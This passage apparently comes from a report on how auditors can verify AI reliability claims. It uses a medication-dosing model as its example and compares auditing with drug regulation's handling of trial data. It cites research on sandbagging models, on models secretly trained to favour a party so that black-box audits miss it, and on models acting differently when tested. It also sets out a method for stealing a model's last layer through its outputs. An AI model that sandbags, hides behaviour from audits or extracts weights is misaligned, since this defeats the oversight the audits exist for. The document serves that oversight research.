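Parulekar and Liu found that the search often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It splits activations into parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent, which they aren't. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves activations towards the target in stages, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

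The best method depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A regulator worried about missed failures might prefer estimates that are too high, but a developer denied a licence because of an overestimate would have good reason to object. The original evaluation also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which no regulator would have. It covered only single-token predictions from models with one, two or four layers, and predicting a dangerous sentence about a dose is a very different task.

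In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each query's chance of producing a harmful answer and extrapolated from the ten highest to a larger set of queries.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 medication questions has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing an overdose, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The auditor can therefore predict a serious problem without having seen any overdoses.

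Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

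Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single query to compute but misses other wordings of that answer. Jones and colleagues also made accurate forecasts from repeated sampling, which needs only black-box access. That experiment took at least a million answers, with 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries.

The method assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts will tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test. If a few parents give a child's weight in pounds but no test question does, the forecast won't include the risk from those parents' questions. A forecast that is usually within a factor of ten is a useful warning that more testing is needed, but it can't verify a limit of 1 in 1,000.

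### What queries alone can still do

Auditors don't always need deeper access to measure rare failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured them using only models' answers. They wrote maths problems as templates with blanks for names and numbers, and found that a few values caused most of the mistakes. On one template, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7.

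Kim and colleagues' method fills a question template with random values, notes which values appear in the failures, and uses those values more often in the next round. It then corrects the estimated failure rate for using them more often, just as importance sampling corrects for a modified model. Random testing needed 156 times as many answers in the method's best case, and less than four times as many in another. The method also revealed differences between models that an ordinary test would probably miss. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

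An auditor could test the medication model the same way, using a template with blanks for the drug, age, weight and kidney function, and filling them with values in the proportions found in the logs. The method would work less well for failures caused by unusual phrasing, because a template doesn't vary the phrasing. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong. This filters out random errors and makes the remaining failures easier to predict, but a patient gets only one answer, which could be one of those errors.

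*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce an answer longer than some limit, a tenth of those exceed a higher limit, and a tenth of those exceed a third, still higher limit. The chance of exceeding the third limit is then 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. At each step, the method generates new prompts similar to those that produced the longest answers. The paper uses this method to estimate the chance of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 queries.

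The size of a recommended dose, as a share of the maximum, could provide similar steps for claim (c). But Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their results as failure rates in actual use, because their prompts were strings of tokens chosen using another model's vocabulary, not questions from users. The method could suggest that one model is more likely than another to recommend an overdose, but not how many patients would receive one.

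### Searching for a single overdose

Claim (c) is that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose, so an auditor can disprove it by finding one recommendation above that dose. With black-box access, the auditor can vary a question and keep the versions that bring the recommended dose closer to the limit. This is slow, because many changes have no visible effect on the answer.

Gradients make the search more efficient. The auditor picks an overdose the model might recommend, calculates how each possible change to the question would affect the probability of that recommendation, tries the most promising changes, and repeats. An auditor with the weights can also search over activations, which can change smoothly in any direction, whereas a question can only change one word or token at a time. Another option is to fine-tune a copy of the model on a few overdoses and see how readily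 it recommends others.

These methods produce different kinds of evidence. A gradient search produces a question that anyone can type, and if the ordinary product recommends an overdose in reply, claim (c) is false. If a model that the auditor has fine-tuned or steered recommends an overdose, that only suggests where to look and doesn't refute the claim, because no patient uses that model.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested models that had been trained to remove harmful abilities, attacking them both through their inputs and by altering their weights or activations. The success of some kinds of tampering correlated with that of input attacks the researchers had held back. Tampering can therefore show how a model might respond to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

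This evidence may not carry over to drug doses. The study was about abilities that developers had tried to suppress, whereas a wrong dose may just come from a gap in the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning on overdoses could teach the model a mistake it would never have made, and could also make it get many other things wrong. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for running such tests, helps to detect this wider damage by measuring a model's general ability after tampering as well as its harmfulness.

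If the search finds nothing, claim (c) could still be false, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ inputs of 50 tokens, too many to test them all. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also get stuck before it finds the worst input, or cover the wrong kind of input.

They also point out the opposite problem, that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice. This is a problem for claim (a), because a meaningless string of tokens that no patient would type has almost no effect on the failure rate. Such a failure still disproves claim (c), because "never" includes strange questions. A developer who wants to exclude strange questions should state that in the claim.

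An auditor who finds no flaws in a model can test the search method on copies of the model with planted flaws, such as a tendency to double the dose of one drug. If the method finds 9 out of 10 planted flaws, then finding none in the real model is better evidence that it has none than the same result from an untested method. It still isn't proof, since real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

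### How far proof can reach

Formal verification tries to prove that a system has some property for every allowed input. For a neural network, this requires the weights. One common method starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. If the claim is that an output stays below some limit, the method proves it when the highest value calculated for that output is below the limit.

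The calculated ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose a network copies a number between 0 and 1 into two neurons, then subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks each neuron separately uses only the range of each value, 0 to 1, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range useless. More careful methods keep track of how neurons vary together, but they take much more computation.

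Verification has therefore worked best on small networks and simple properties, such as that no slight change to a particular image alters its label. Claim (c) is much harder to prove, even apart from the size of the model. A proof would need an exact definition of "recommends more than the maximum dose" that covers every way of expressing a dose in words. The proof would also have to cover every question patients might ask, not just small changes to one question.

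The ordinary program that blocks high doses is a better target for proof. A verifier could show that the program blocks every dose it reads from an answer that exceeds the maximum listed for that drug. The auditor would still have to check that the program reads doses correctly and that the list is up to date.

Researchers have also looked for methods between sampling and proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, calculates a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs. The method was more efficient than sampling, but the networks were simple and untrained, with random weights. A similar method for trained language models could in principle estimate claim (a) directly, since that claim concerns an average, but it would still need a mathematical description of what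 patients ask.

### Probes and features

An auditor could use a probe to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but can't treat the share of flagged answers as the failure rate, because the probe also makes mistakes, especially on questions unlike those it was trained on.

Rare failures also leave very little to train a probe on. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested probes for detecting spam and dishonesty. With only 1 to 10 examples of the target behaviour, probes performed better on average when trained alongside many ordinary examples than with equal numbers of each. Adding variations written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, although too many made the probes worse. These results are encouraging for someone building a monitor, but an auditor with ten known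 overdoses would struggle to both train a probe and measure how many overdoses it misses.

A probe can still reduce the number of answers people must read to measure a failure rate, if people make the final judgement. Suppose the auditor has 100,000 of the medication model's answers, 100 of them wrong, and the 1,000 answers the probe scores highest include 80 of the wrong ones. Pharmacists read all 1,000, plus a random 3,000 of the remaining 99,000. To estimate the total number of wrong answers, the auditor multiplies the number found in the random sample by 33 and adds the number found in the first 1,000.

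The standard error of the result is about 25 wrong answers. If the pharmacists had read 4,000 answers chosen entirely at random, it would have been about 49, and they would have had to read more than 13,000 to match the probe-assisted result. A worse probe would save less work but wouldn't bias the estimate, so the regulator doesn't have to trust the probe. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests the same general approach for rare failures, which is to choose a sample that makes them more likely and then correct the estimate for that choice.

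Feature analysis typically uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into parts, called features, that people may be able to interpret. An auditor might find, for example, that a feature associated with children's doses doesn't activate when a parent writes "my little one". This would help explain a failure and suggest other questions to try. But the auditor would still have to ask those questions and grade the answers to learn how often the model is wrong.

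In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of researchers prepared ten models, and another group tried to identify which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Probes and sparse autoencoders showed promise, but the researchers tried them only afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Ten models and a single team of auditors were also too few to estimate a detection rate. A regulator can use both methods to decide what to test, but shouldn't accept either as evidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

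### Do auditors with deeper access do better?

A fair comparison would give many auditing teams the same models and vary only their access. This is expensive because a team that has learned the answer can't be tested on the same models again. Studies that compare methods instead of teams are easier to run, but their results are mixed.

Angell and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence for white-box access. They used the same models, requests and grader for both methods, and steering cut the number of samples at least tenfold. There is also evidence that black-box methods can miss a hidden behaviour completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to secretly favour a particular party. Five black-box techniques had a detection rate of 0% when the auditors didn't know which party the model favoured, even if they knew what triggered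 the behaviour. This result doesn't show that auditors with the weights would have succeeded.

Other results are less favourable to deeper access. Probes don't reliably beat log-probabilities as confidence scores. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, even methods that used gradients to search for inputs often gave an estimate of zero for events that did happen. Kim and colleagues' best saving with queries alone was 156-fold, larger than any Angell and colleagues reported with weights, but the tasks were too different to show that one method is better.

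For claim (a), deeper access mainly reduces the number of queries needed. A regulator can usually run a few thousand more queries instead, which avoids the security risks of sharing weights. The case for white-box access is much stronger for claim (c).

Regulators with deeper access still need to test the product itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit requires, partly because the results of black-box tests reflect how the system behaves in use.

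## What drug regulators see, and how far the comparison holds

A drug regulator can't easily repeat a clinical trial, which may take years and involve thousands of patients, so it judges most medicines from evidence the company collected. An AI auditor is in much the same position when a developer supports a reliability claim with its own tests. Drug agencies have dealt with this problem for decades and still differ on how much of the company's evidence they need to see.

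### Three depths of checking

Suppose a company tests a blood-pressure drug at 60 hospitals. At one of them, a nurse measures a patient's pressure as 150 and writes it in the chart, but someone types 130 into the trial database. The company then reports the average pressure in each group.

A regulator that reads only the report is relying on the company's summary. It can check whether the conclusions follow from the averages, but it has to trust the averages.

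A regulator with patient-level data has each participant's record in a form it can reanalyse. It can recalculate the averages, see which patients the company left out, and try other statistical methods. But it can't tell from the data that a value entered as 130 should be 150. To find that mistake, an inspector has to visit the hospital and compare the database with the patient's chart, which is the source record.

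The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works at all three depths. Its officials described the system in *FDA Regulatory Review*, part of a 1999 Institute of Medicine workshop report. Reviewers check whether the company followed the protocol (the trial's written plan), whether its tables agree with its patient listings, and whether its clinical judgements, such as a patient's cause of death, are reasonable. Reviewers often spent half or more of their time on an application checking whether the data were valid.

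In 1997, inspectors visited 302 US investigators, the doctors who run trials at each site. They found that about 40% had no violations, 56% had correctable problems, and 3% had major ones. One investigator had enrolled a quarter of his patients from undocumented sites. Another had broken the blinding (the rule that hides who gets which treatment) halfway through the study, and had treatment records dated before the person named in them started working there. A table of patients' results wouldn't necessarily reveal these problems.

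An inspection took about 70 hours and cost $7,350, so the FDA could visit only a few sites. For the new drugs it approved in 1997, it inspected 2 to 13 US sites per application. In the 60-hospital trial, five random visits would have only an 8% chance of including one particular bad hospital. The FDA instead chose the sites that most affected the result. This was sensible, but it meant the findings didn't represent investigators in general.

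One bad investigator could also affect many products. The FDA looked at six investigators who had committed serious misconduct and found that one had worked on 91 applications for 47 companies. Companies had excluded the six investigators' data from their applications without reporting the investigators to the FDA. A careless grading contractor could similarly affect many AI developers if they all used it.

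### Which agencies receive patient-level data

*From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022) compared six leading drug regulators for the medical journal *BMJ*. Only the FDA and Japan's agency routinely received patient-level data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the British, Australian and Canadian agencies could ask for it. Australia's agency said it had not seen the source data from the covid-19 vaccine trials and had evaluated the manufacturer's aggregate data instead.

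In Europe, companies submit either summaries or PDF listings of individual patients' results, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Reviewers can look up individual patients in the PDFs, but can't easily recalculate a trial's results from them.

EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025) explains that existing law already lets the agency require patient-level data during an assessment, and that the company must answer fully and promptly. But a reviewer needs some reason to ask, and may not find one in a well-written summary.

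In the United States, reanalysis is a normal part of the review. An archived FDA guide, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes how it works:

1. A medical reviewer tests the company's conclusion, for instance by looking at a group of patients that the company didn't analyse separately, or by disagreeing about which patients should count.
2. If the results differ from the company's, the reviewer is likely to ask a statistical reviewer to reanalyse the data.
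3. Each reviewer writes an evaluation with a recommendation.
4. A division or office director weighs the recommendations and sends the company an action letter with the decision and the reasons for it.

The FDA's review of olaparib for advanced prostate cancer shows how access to primary trial data can change a regulator's decision. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) reports that the FDA was concerned that the company's trial had mixed different kinds of patient, and found that those without a BRCA gene variation might do worse. Readers of the published trial could not have seen this. The FDA raised the problem at a public meeting of its cancer advisers, then approved the drug only for patients with the variation.

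Some invented numbers show how an average can hide such a difference. If a drug delays the disease by 20 months in a tenth of patients and speeds it up by half a month in the rest, the average benefit is

0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.55 months

A regulator that saw only the average might approve the drug for everyone, including the nine patients in ten whom it slightly harms. In the same way, an average hid the medication model's poor answers about children.

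### The European pilot and the new law

In September 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data with their applications. Regulators could rerun the companies' analyses or run their own. EMA doesn't consult the company before running an analysis, but it shares the method and results so that the company can respond. AI auditors could reasonably copy this arrangement, since the company can't steer the analysis but can still point out mistakes.

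EMA's pilot had included five applications by December 2023, when the agency surveyed the regulators and companies taking part. Its interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, found that 83% of respondents saw added value for assessing medicines and 93% for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Respondents thought statistical analysis was most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute. The report found no evidence that the extra work had impaired assessments, but regulators needed more expertise in statistics and programming.

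These percentages are weak evidence that reanalysis improves decisions. The participants had volunteered, there were only five applications, and the 83% includes anyone who saw value in at least one of several areas. A better test would be to reanalyse a random sample of applications and count how often the regulator's conclusion changed.

By June 2025 the pilot had reached ten applications, and EMA had extended it until further notice. In a presentation to industry, *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, Psarelli (2025) described preparations for "potential implementation" and estimated that the new EU pharmaceutical law would take effect in 2028 or later. The analysis would be deeper for complex applications or uncooperative companies. The trade publication Pink Sheet ran a more definite headline, *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*.

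The EU has since adopted the law. It was published on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

The law moves Europe towards American practice, but how far is less clear. The final compromise text of the directive (Council of the EU, 2026) requires companies to submit detailed summaries and "supportive raw data" with their trial results. It refers to two other articles for the terms, one of which covers how authorities examine applications, so the requirement doesn't by itself establish that every application must include a complete dataset. The European Commission's original proposal envisaged systematic submission at the time of filing.

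The law firm Ropes & Gray adds, in *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026), that the reform expressly permits EMA to use personal health data from clinical trials. This permission does not commit EMA to reanalysing the data. Most of the law starts to apply in December 2028, but that date is not a deadline for reanalysing every trial.

### What reanalysis has found

A prominent publication reported that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs, based on six months of results. The protocol had specified one year, and regulators' analysis of the one-year results did not confirm the benefit. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of how much the timing of a measurement can matter.

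Suppose 10 patients on a new drug have major bleeding in the first six months and 22 do in the next six, compared with 20 and then 13 on an old drug. A report covering only the first six months would make the new drug seem to halve the risk, even though every number in it was correct. The totals for the full year are 32 and 33. A developer could mislead in the same way by reporting the medication model's accuracy on patients' first questions and leaving out their follow-up questions.

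Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a simpler error in a 2018 trial of a programme to help people manage chronic lung disease. A coding error had swapped the two groups, so the published paper reported a benefit when the programme had done harm. The trial's researchers found the error during a later analysis of the same data and retracted the paper after ten months.

Craven's article covers a commentary in *JAMA Oncology* that compared published trials of three cancer drugs with the FDA's reviews. Besides olaparib, the commentary discussed sotorasib and ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy. The sotorasib trial was open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. The FDA found that the hospitals' own readings of scans favoured sotorasib, and that the company had triggered rereadings that changed the interim results. For ciltacabtagene autoleucel, the FDA found more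 deaths from side effects in the first 90 days and a trend towards worse survival in the first ten months. The published papers did not make these problems clear.

These cases prove that patient-level review can find serious problems, but not how often it does. The drugs in the commentary were all ones that the FDA had taken to its advisers, and those are likely to be the controversial ones. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard told Craven that the FDA consults its advisers on only 5% to 10% of new drug approvals.

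Burgwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 35% of published reanalyses reached different conclusions from the original studies. That figure probably overstates how often reanalysis would change the conclusions of trials in general, because researchers have more reason to reanalyse a trial they doubt, and journals have more reason to publish a surprising result. Some of the disagreements also come from reasonable differences in method.

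Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, avoided the first problem by choosing trials at random. They sampled 62 of the 292 main trials behind medicines approved in Europe between 2017 and 2019, asked the companies for the patient-level data, and received it for ten. One researcher, who hadn't seen the published results, then reanalysed each trial from its protocol. The original conclusions held up in all ten, although for five the team had to compare its analysis with the company's plan first.

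This is reassuring about those ten trials, but ten is a small sample. With no failures in ten, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of trials that would fail reanalysis is about 26%. Companies may also be more willing to share data when they expect reanalysis to confirm the result.

The reanalyses weren't straightforward even with the data. In one trial of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, the researchers mistakenly included six patients who had not been randomly assigned to a treatment, and confirmed the mistake only when the company sent the assignment list two months later. In two diabetes trials, the company had deleted patients' body weights to protect their privacy. A regulator whose result differs from the company's therefore can't assume the company is wrong, and needs good documentation as well as the data.

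The 52 trials with missing data may matter more than the ten successes. Forty of them belonged to companies that had a data-sharing policy. Some companies cited confidentiality or studies still in progress, and others judged that the request lacked scientific merit. When data arrived, the median wait was 253 days. Siebert and colleagues were outside researchers with no legal power to demand the data, so their experience is evidence against relying on voluntary promises, not against regulators' powers. An AI auditor who waited 253 days for records might receive them after the developer had replaced the model.

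### Decisions that data didn't settle

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers voted against it. It based the approval on evidence that the drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Demasi notes that experts disputed whether this showed that patients would benefit. Kesselheim, one of the advisers, resigned in protest. Later that year the EMA, which didn't routinely receive patient-level data, recommended refusing the drug.

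The dispute was about what standard the evidence had to meet, not about the FDA's access to the data, and more access would not have settled it. A regulator with every record of the medication model's tests would still have to decide whether one wrong answer in 1,000 is acceptable.

In Demasi's figures, the FDA's main drug centre approved 69% of the new medicines it decided on, compared with 88% at the EMA, 94% in Australia and 98.5% in Britain. The FDA also used faster approval routes for 68% of its new drugs in 2020, a larger share than at any of the other agencies. These figures can't show whether patient-level data makes an agency stricter, because the agencies also differ in other ways. For example, they receive different applications and may count withdrawals differently.

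### Registration and publication

Reanalysis works better when the regulator knows what the company planned. In the celecoxib case, the protocol showed that the trial was supposed to last a year. Trial registries make some of these plans public by having companies describe a trial, including its main outcome, before it starts. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005, and a US law passed in 2007 requires it for most drug trials after the earliest phase.

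Registration makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the results, or to hide a trial that failed. In the ten trials they could check, Siebert and colleagues found no change to the main outcome, but they did find one misleading report. In an esketamine trial, the higher dose failed, and under the protocol the company should not then have tested the lower one. The published paper gave a result for the lower dose anyway and described the trial as supportive evidence.

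Registering AI tests is a good idea, but developers could get around it more easily than drug companies can get around trial registration. Hundreds of doctors, patients and ethics committees would know about a drug trial in 60 hospitals, so a company can't run one secretly. But an AI developer can put 3,000 questions to a model overnight, see that it passes, and register the "planned" test the next morning. Registration would prevent this only if the developer didn't have the questions beforehand, so the auditor should write them or keep them secret until the test.

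Publishing trial data is separate from giving it to a regulator. In 2014, the EMA adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit. A second stage would add patient-level data, but no date had been set when Siebert and colleagues wrote. In the United States, researchers sued for the data behind the FDA's approval of Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine. The FDA proposed releasing 500 pages a month, which would have taken about 75 years, but a judge ordered it to finish in eight months.

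Joseph Ross of Yale pointed out to Craven that companies give the FDA data to get their products approved, not to have the agency publish it. He still wants the FDA's own reviews to be easier to find. A similar approach would suit AI audits. Patients' questions to the medication model are private, and test questions soon become useless once published, but the auditor can withhold both and still disclose its conclusions.

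### What corresponds to what

The comparison with AI is clearest when each kind of trial evidence has a counterpart in a reliability test.

| Drug trial | Test of an AI model |
|---|---|
| Company's summary of the results | Overall score |
| Patient-level data | Item-level records (every prompt, output, score and setting) |
| Hospital charts | Original server logs and the graders' own marks |
| Protocol | Test plan written in advance |
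| Approved use, dose and patients | Operating conditions |
| How the drug works in the body | Weights, activations and gradients |
| Side effects reported after approval | Usage logs and complaints |

Patient-level data record what happened in a test, whereas weights are part of the product and contain no record of which questions the developer asked the model or how the answers were graded. Weights are therefore not the AI version of patient-level data, even though both are what companies are most reluctant to share.

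For example, suppose the medication model's developer reports 4 wrong answers out of 10,000. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.09%, which supports claim (a), that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong. The item-level records show that the pharmacists marked another 300 answers "unclear" and that the developer left them out. When the auditor's own pharmacists grade these 300, they find 8 wrong. The total is now 12 wrong out of 10,300, or 0.12%, and the test no longer supports the claim. The FDA has the same dispute with companies over which patients should count.

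The sotorasib trial suggests that the auditor should also check whether the developer had only the failed answers reconsidered. If pharmacists mark 12 answers as wrong and the developer asks them to reconsider only those 12, every change of mind lowers the failure rate, while any wrong answers they accepted by mistake stay accepted. The auditor needs the original marks as well as the final ones, and should have a sample of the accepted answers regraded.

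Like trial data, item-level records can be false, so auditors also need something like a site inspection. An auditor could pick records at random and compare them with the server logs. If the developer had altered 100 of the 10,000 records, an auditor who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a developer could hide 8 wrong answers by altering 8 records, and the same auditor would have a 22% chance of finding any of them. When failures are this rare, a few false records can change the verdict, so a fresh test is a better safeguard.

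The format of the records also matters. An auditor who received a developer's item-level records as thousands of pages of PDFs would be in the same position as Europe's drug reviewers.

### Approving what nobody fully understands

Drug regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works. The US label for esketamine says the mechanism of its antidepressant effect is unknown. The FDA approved it based on patients' outcomes in trials, which reviewers can check without knowing the mechanism.

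This supports the view that an auditor can verify claim (a) without white-box access. The aducanumab case also supports it, by showing the limits of internal evidence. The FDA had evidence about what the drug did inside the brain, but it was disputed whether this meant that patients would get better. An auditor who passed the medication model because a probe found healthy-looking activations, without grading its answers, would similarly be inferring good performance from internal evidence.

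Drug regulation is less helpful for claim (c), that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose. Regulators don't ask companies to prove that a drug never causes harm. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept this uncertainty, put known risks on the label, and watch for rare side effects after approval. An AI regulator could do the same for rare overdose recommendations, but this would manage the risk without verifying the claim.

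Being in a trial also doesn't change how a medicine works, but it might change how patients and doctors behave, so good trials hide who is getting which drug. An AI auditor can easily hide from the graders which model wrote an answer. It is harder to keep the model from detecting that it is being tested, and a model that detects this might behave differently.

### Tests that can be run again

The biggest difference is cost. Repeating a one-year trial with thousands of patients to check the company's calculations would be too expensive, so reanalysing the original data is usually the FDA's only practical check. An auditor can test the medication model on 3,000 new questions for the cost of about 100 hours of pharmacists' time.

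For claim (a), the auditor's own test is usually better evidence than a reanalysis of the developer's, because it avoids altered records, leaked questions and unreported attempts. It would also expose an error like the one in the lung-disease trial, such as a developer's grading program that swapped "right" and "wrong", because someone else would grade the new answers.

The developer's records are still necessary in some cases. An auditor can't rerun a test on a version of the model that no longer exists, and a new test won't show how many tests the developer ran. Records can also save money, since an auditor can regrade 3,000 existing answers without setting up a new test. To check a claim that the product makes patients safer, someone has to follow real patients and see whether those who use the medication model take fewer wrong doses. That study would be as hard to repeat as any other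 trial.

### Products that change

A drug's active ingredient stays the same, while a developer may change a model several times in a few months. But drug regulators have a way to handle new versions of a known product. Under the new EU directive, a company that wants to sell a generic drug doesn't have to submit clinical studies if it can show that its product is equivalent to the original, usually by measuring how much of the ingredient reaches the blood and how quickly.

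This shortcut works because the same ingredient in the same amount should have the same effect. Language models have no comparable measurement. Tests that compare two models' outputs can miss a small rise in the failure rate or flag a harmless change. For now, the safest way to show that an update hasn't made the medication model worse is to repeat the reliability test.

Models also have more open-ended uses than drugs do. A drug company has to name the disease, the dose and the patients, and the EU directive requires authorisation for any new therapeutic use. Doctors can prescribe drugs for other purposes, but it is still clear which uses the regulator has assessed. A general-purpose chatbot may answer questions about medication, tax and car repairs in the same conversation. A drug-style approval makes sense only for uses the developer is willing to specify.

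### AI medical devices

The FDA already reviews AI products with specified uses, treating them as medical devices. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at primary-care clinics, the software caught about 87% of those with the disease and cleared about 90% of those without it.

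These are ordinary reliability claims with clear operating conditions. The authorisation covered one camera model and adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with the eye disease. The evidence came from comparing the software's results with expert readings of the patients' eyes, which does not require understanding how the network works internally.

If a device company later makes a significant change to its software, it may need to submit a new application. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

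Suppose a company's plan lets it retrain its eye-disease software for a second camera, provided the new version catches at least 85% of cases. To allow for chance, the whole 95% confidence interval has to be above 85%. The company tests the new version on 400 new photographs of diseased eyes, and the software catches 360, or 90%. The interval runs from about 87% to 93%, so the company can release the update. If the software had caught 348, or 87%, the interval would have started at about 84%, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

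If the plan instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the software ten points worse without breaking the rule. Statisticians call a similar problem in drug trials "biocreep", where each new drug is compared with the previous one and allowed to be slightly less effective. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally reviewed, prevents these small losses from adding up. The company also needs new photographs for each update, for the same reason an auditor needs new questions.

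A plan like this shifts part of the regulator's work from checking results to checking methods in advance. Because the company runs the later tests itself, the regulator needs item-level records to confirm that the company followed the plan.

The medication model could have a similar plan. It might let the developer update the list of maximum doses at any time, but require testing on 3,000 new questions after any change to the weights and another review before adding new uses, such as advice on stopping a drug before surgery. The developer would have to know roughly what changes were coming. Switching to an entirely different underlying model would probably be too large a change for any plan, and the auditor would have to start again.

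## Giving access without giving away the model

Patents protect a drug even after a regulator has seen its formula, but anyone who copies a language model's weights can run the model. AI developers therefore have a stronger reason than drug companies to limit what an auditor sees.

Charnock and colleagues describe the main objections to giving access. Someone could steal the weights. An auditor could uncover trade secrets, or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to the next. A dishonest auditor could use a version of the model with the safety filters off to help plan a cyberattack. Setting up safeguards also takes staff time, and the company may have nobody who has done it before.

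Some of these objections barely apply to the medication model. An auditor can test claim (a), that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, on the ordinary product with its filters on. The objections matter more for claim (c), that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose, because the best methods for finding answers that recommend an overdose use the model's weights.

Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire from each other. The comparison is fair, but auditors add to the risk from employees. If 500 employees can reach the weights, admitting five auditors raises the number of people with access by 1%. Casper and colleagues also suggest that companies may refuse access because an audit might expose poor performance and lead to lawsuits.

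### What leaks through a model's outputs

Even grey-box access can reveal part of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only ordinary customer access to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The attack works because a model's last layer turns a short list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the short list has two numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every list of 100,000 scores is then a mixture of the same two patterns, so a third list can be computed from the first two, and the attacker learns that the model's width (the length of the short list) is two. The attacker can also recover the last layer from these patterns, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Real models have widths in the thousands, so the attacker needs thousands of lists.

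Customers could see log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they could also raise any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used this to push each token into the visible group and work out the hidden scores. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. After they reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make it harder.

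The last layer is a small part of a model. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that outputs can also reveal something about the structure one layer deeper. None of this amounts to stealing a whole model, but a developer may reasonably want to keep its architecture secret.

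An auditor can usually avoid exposing the model by requesting less data. To check how the medication model calculates its confidence, the auditor needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, not the scores of every token the model could have chosen. If a method needs every score, the developer can run the calculation and return only the result.

### Running the auditor's tools on the developer's computers

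The same idea works for white-box access. The auditor sends a program, the developer's server runs it on the model, and the auditor receives the results but not the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early, limited example. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors build their tests on a mock model that they can inspect fully, then submit the tests to run on the real one.

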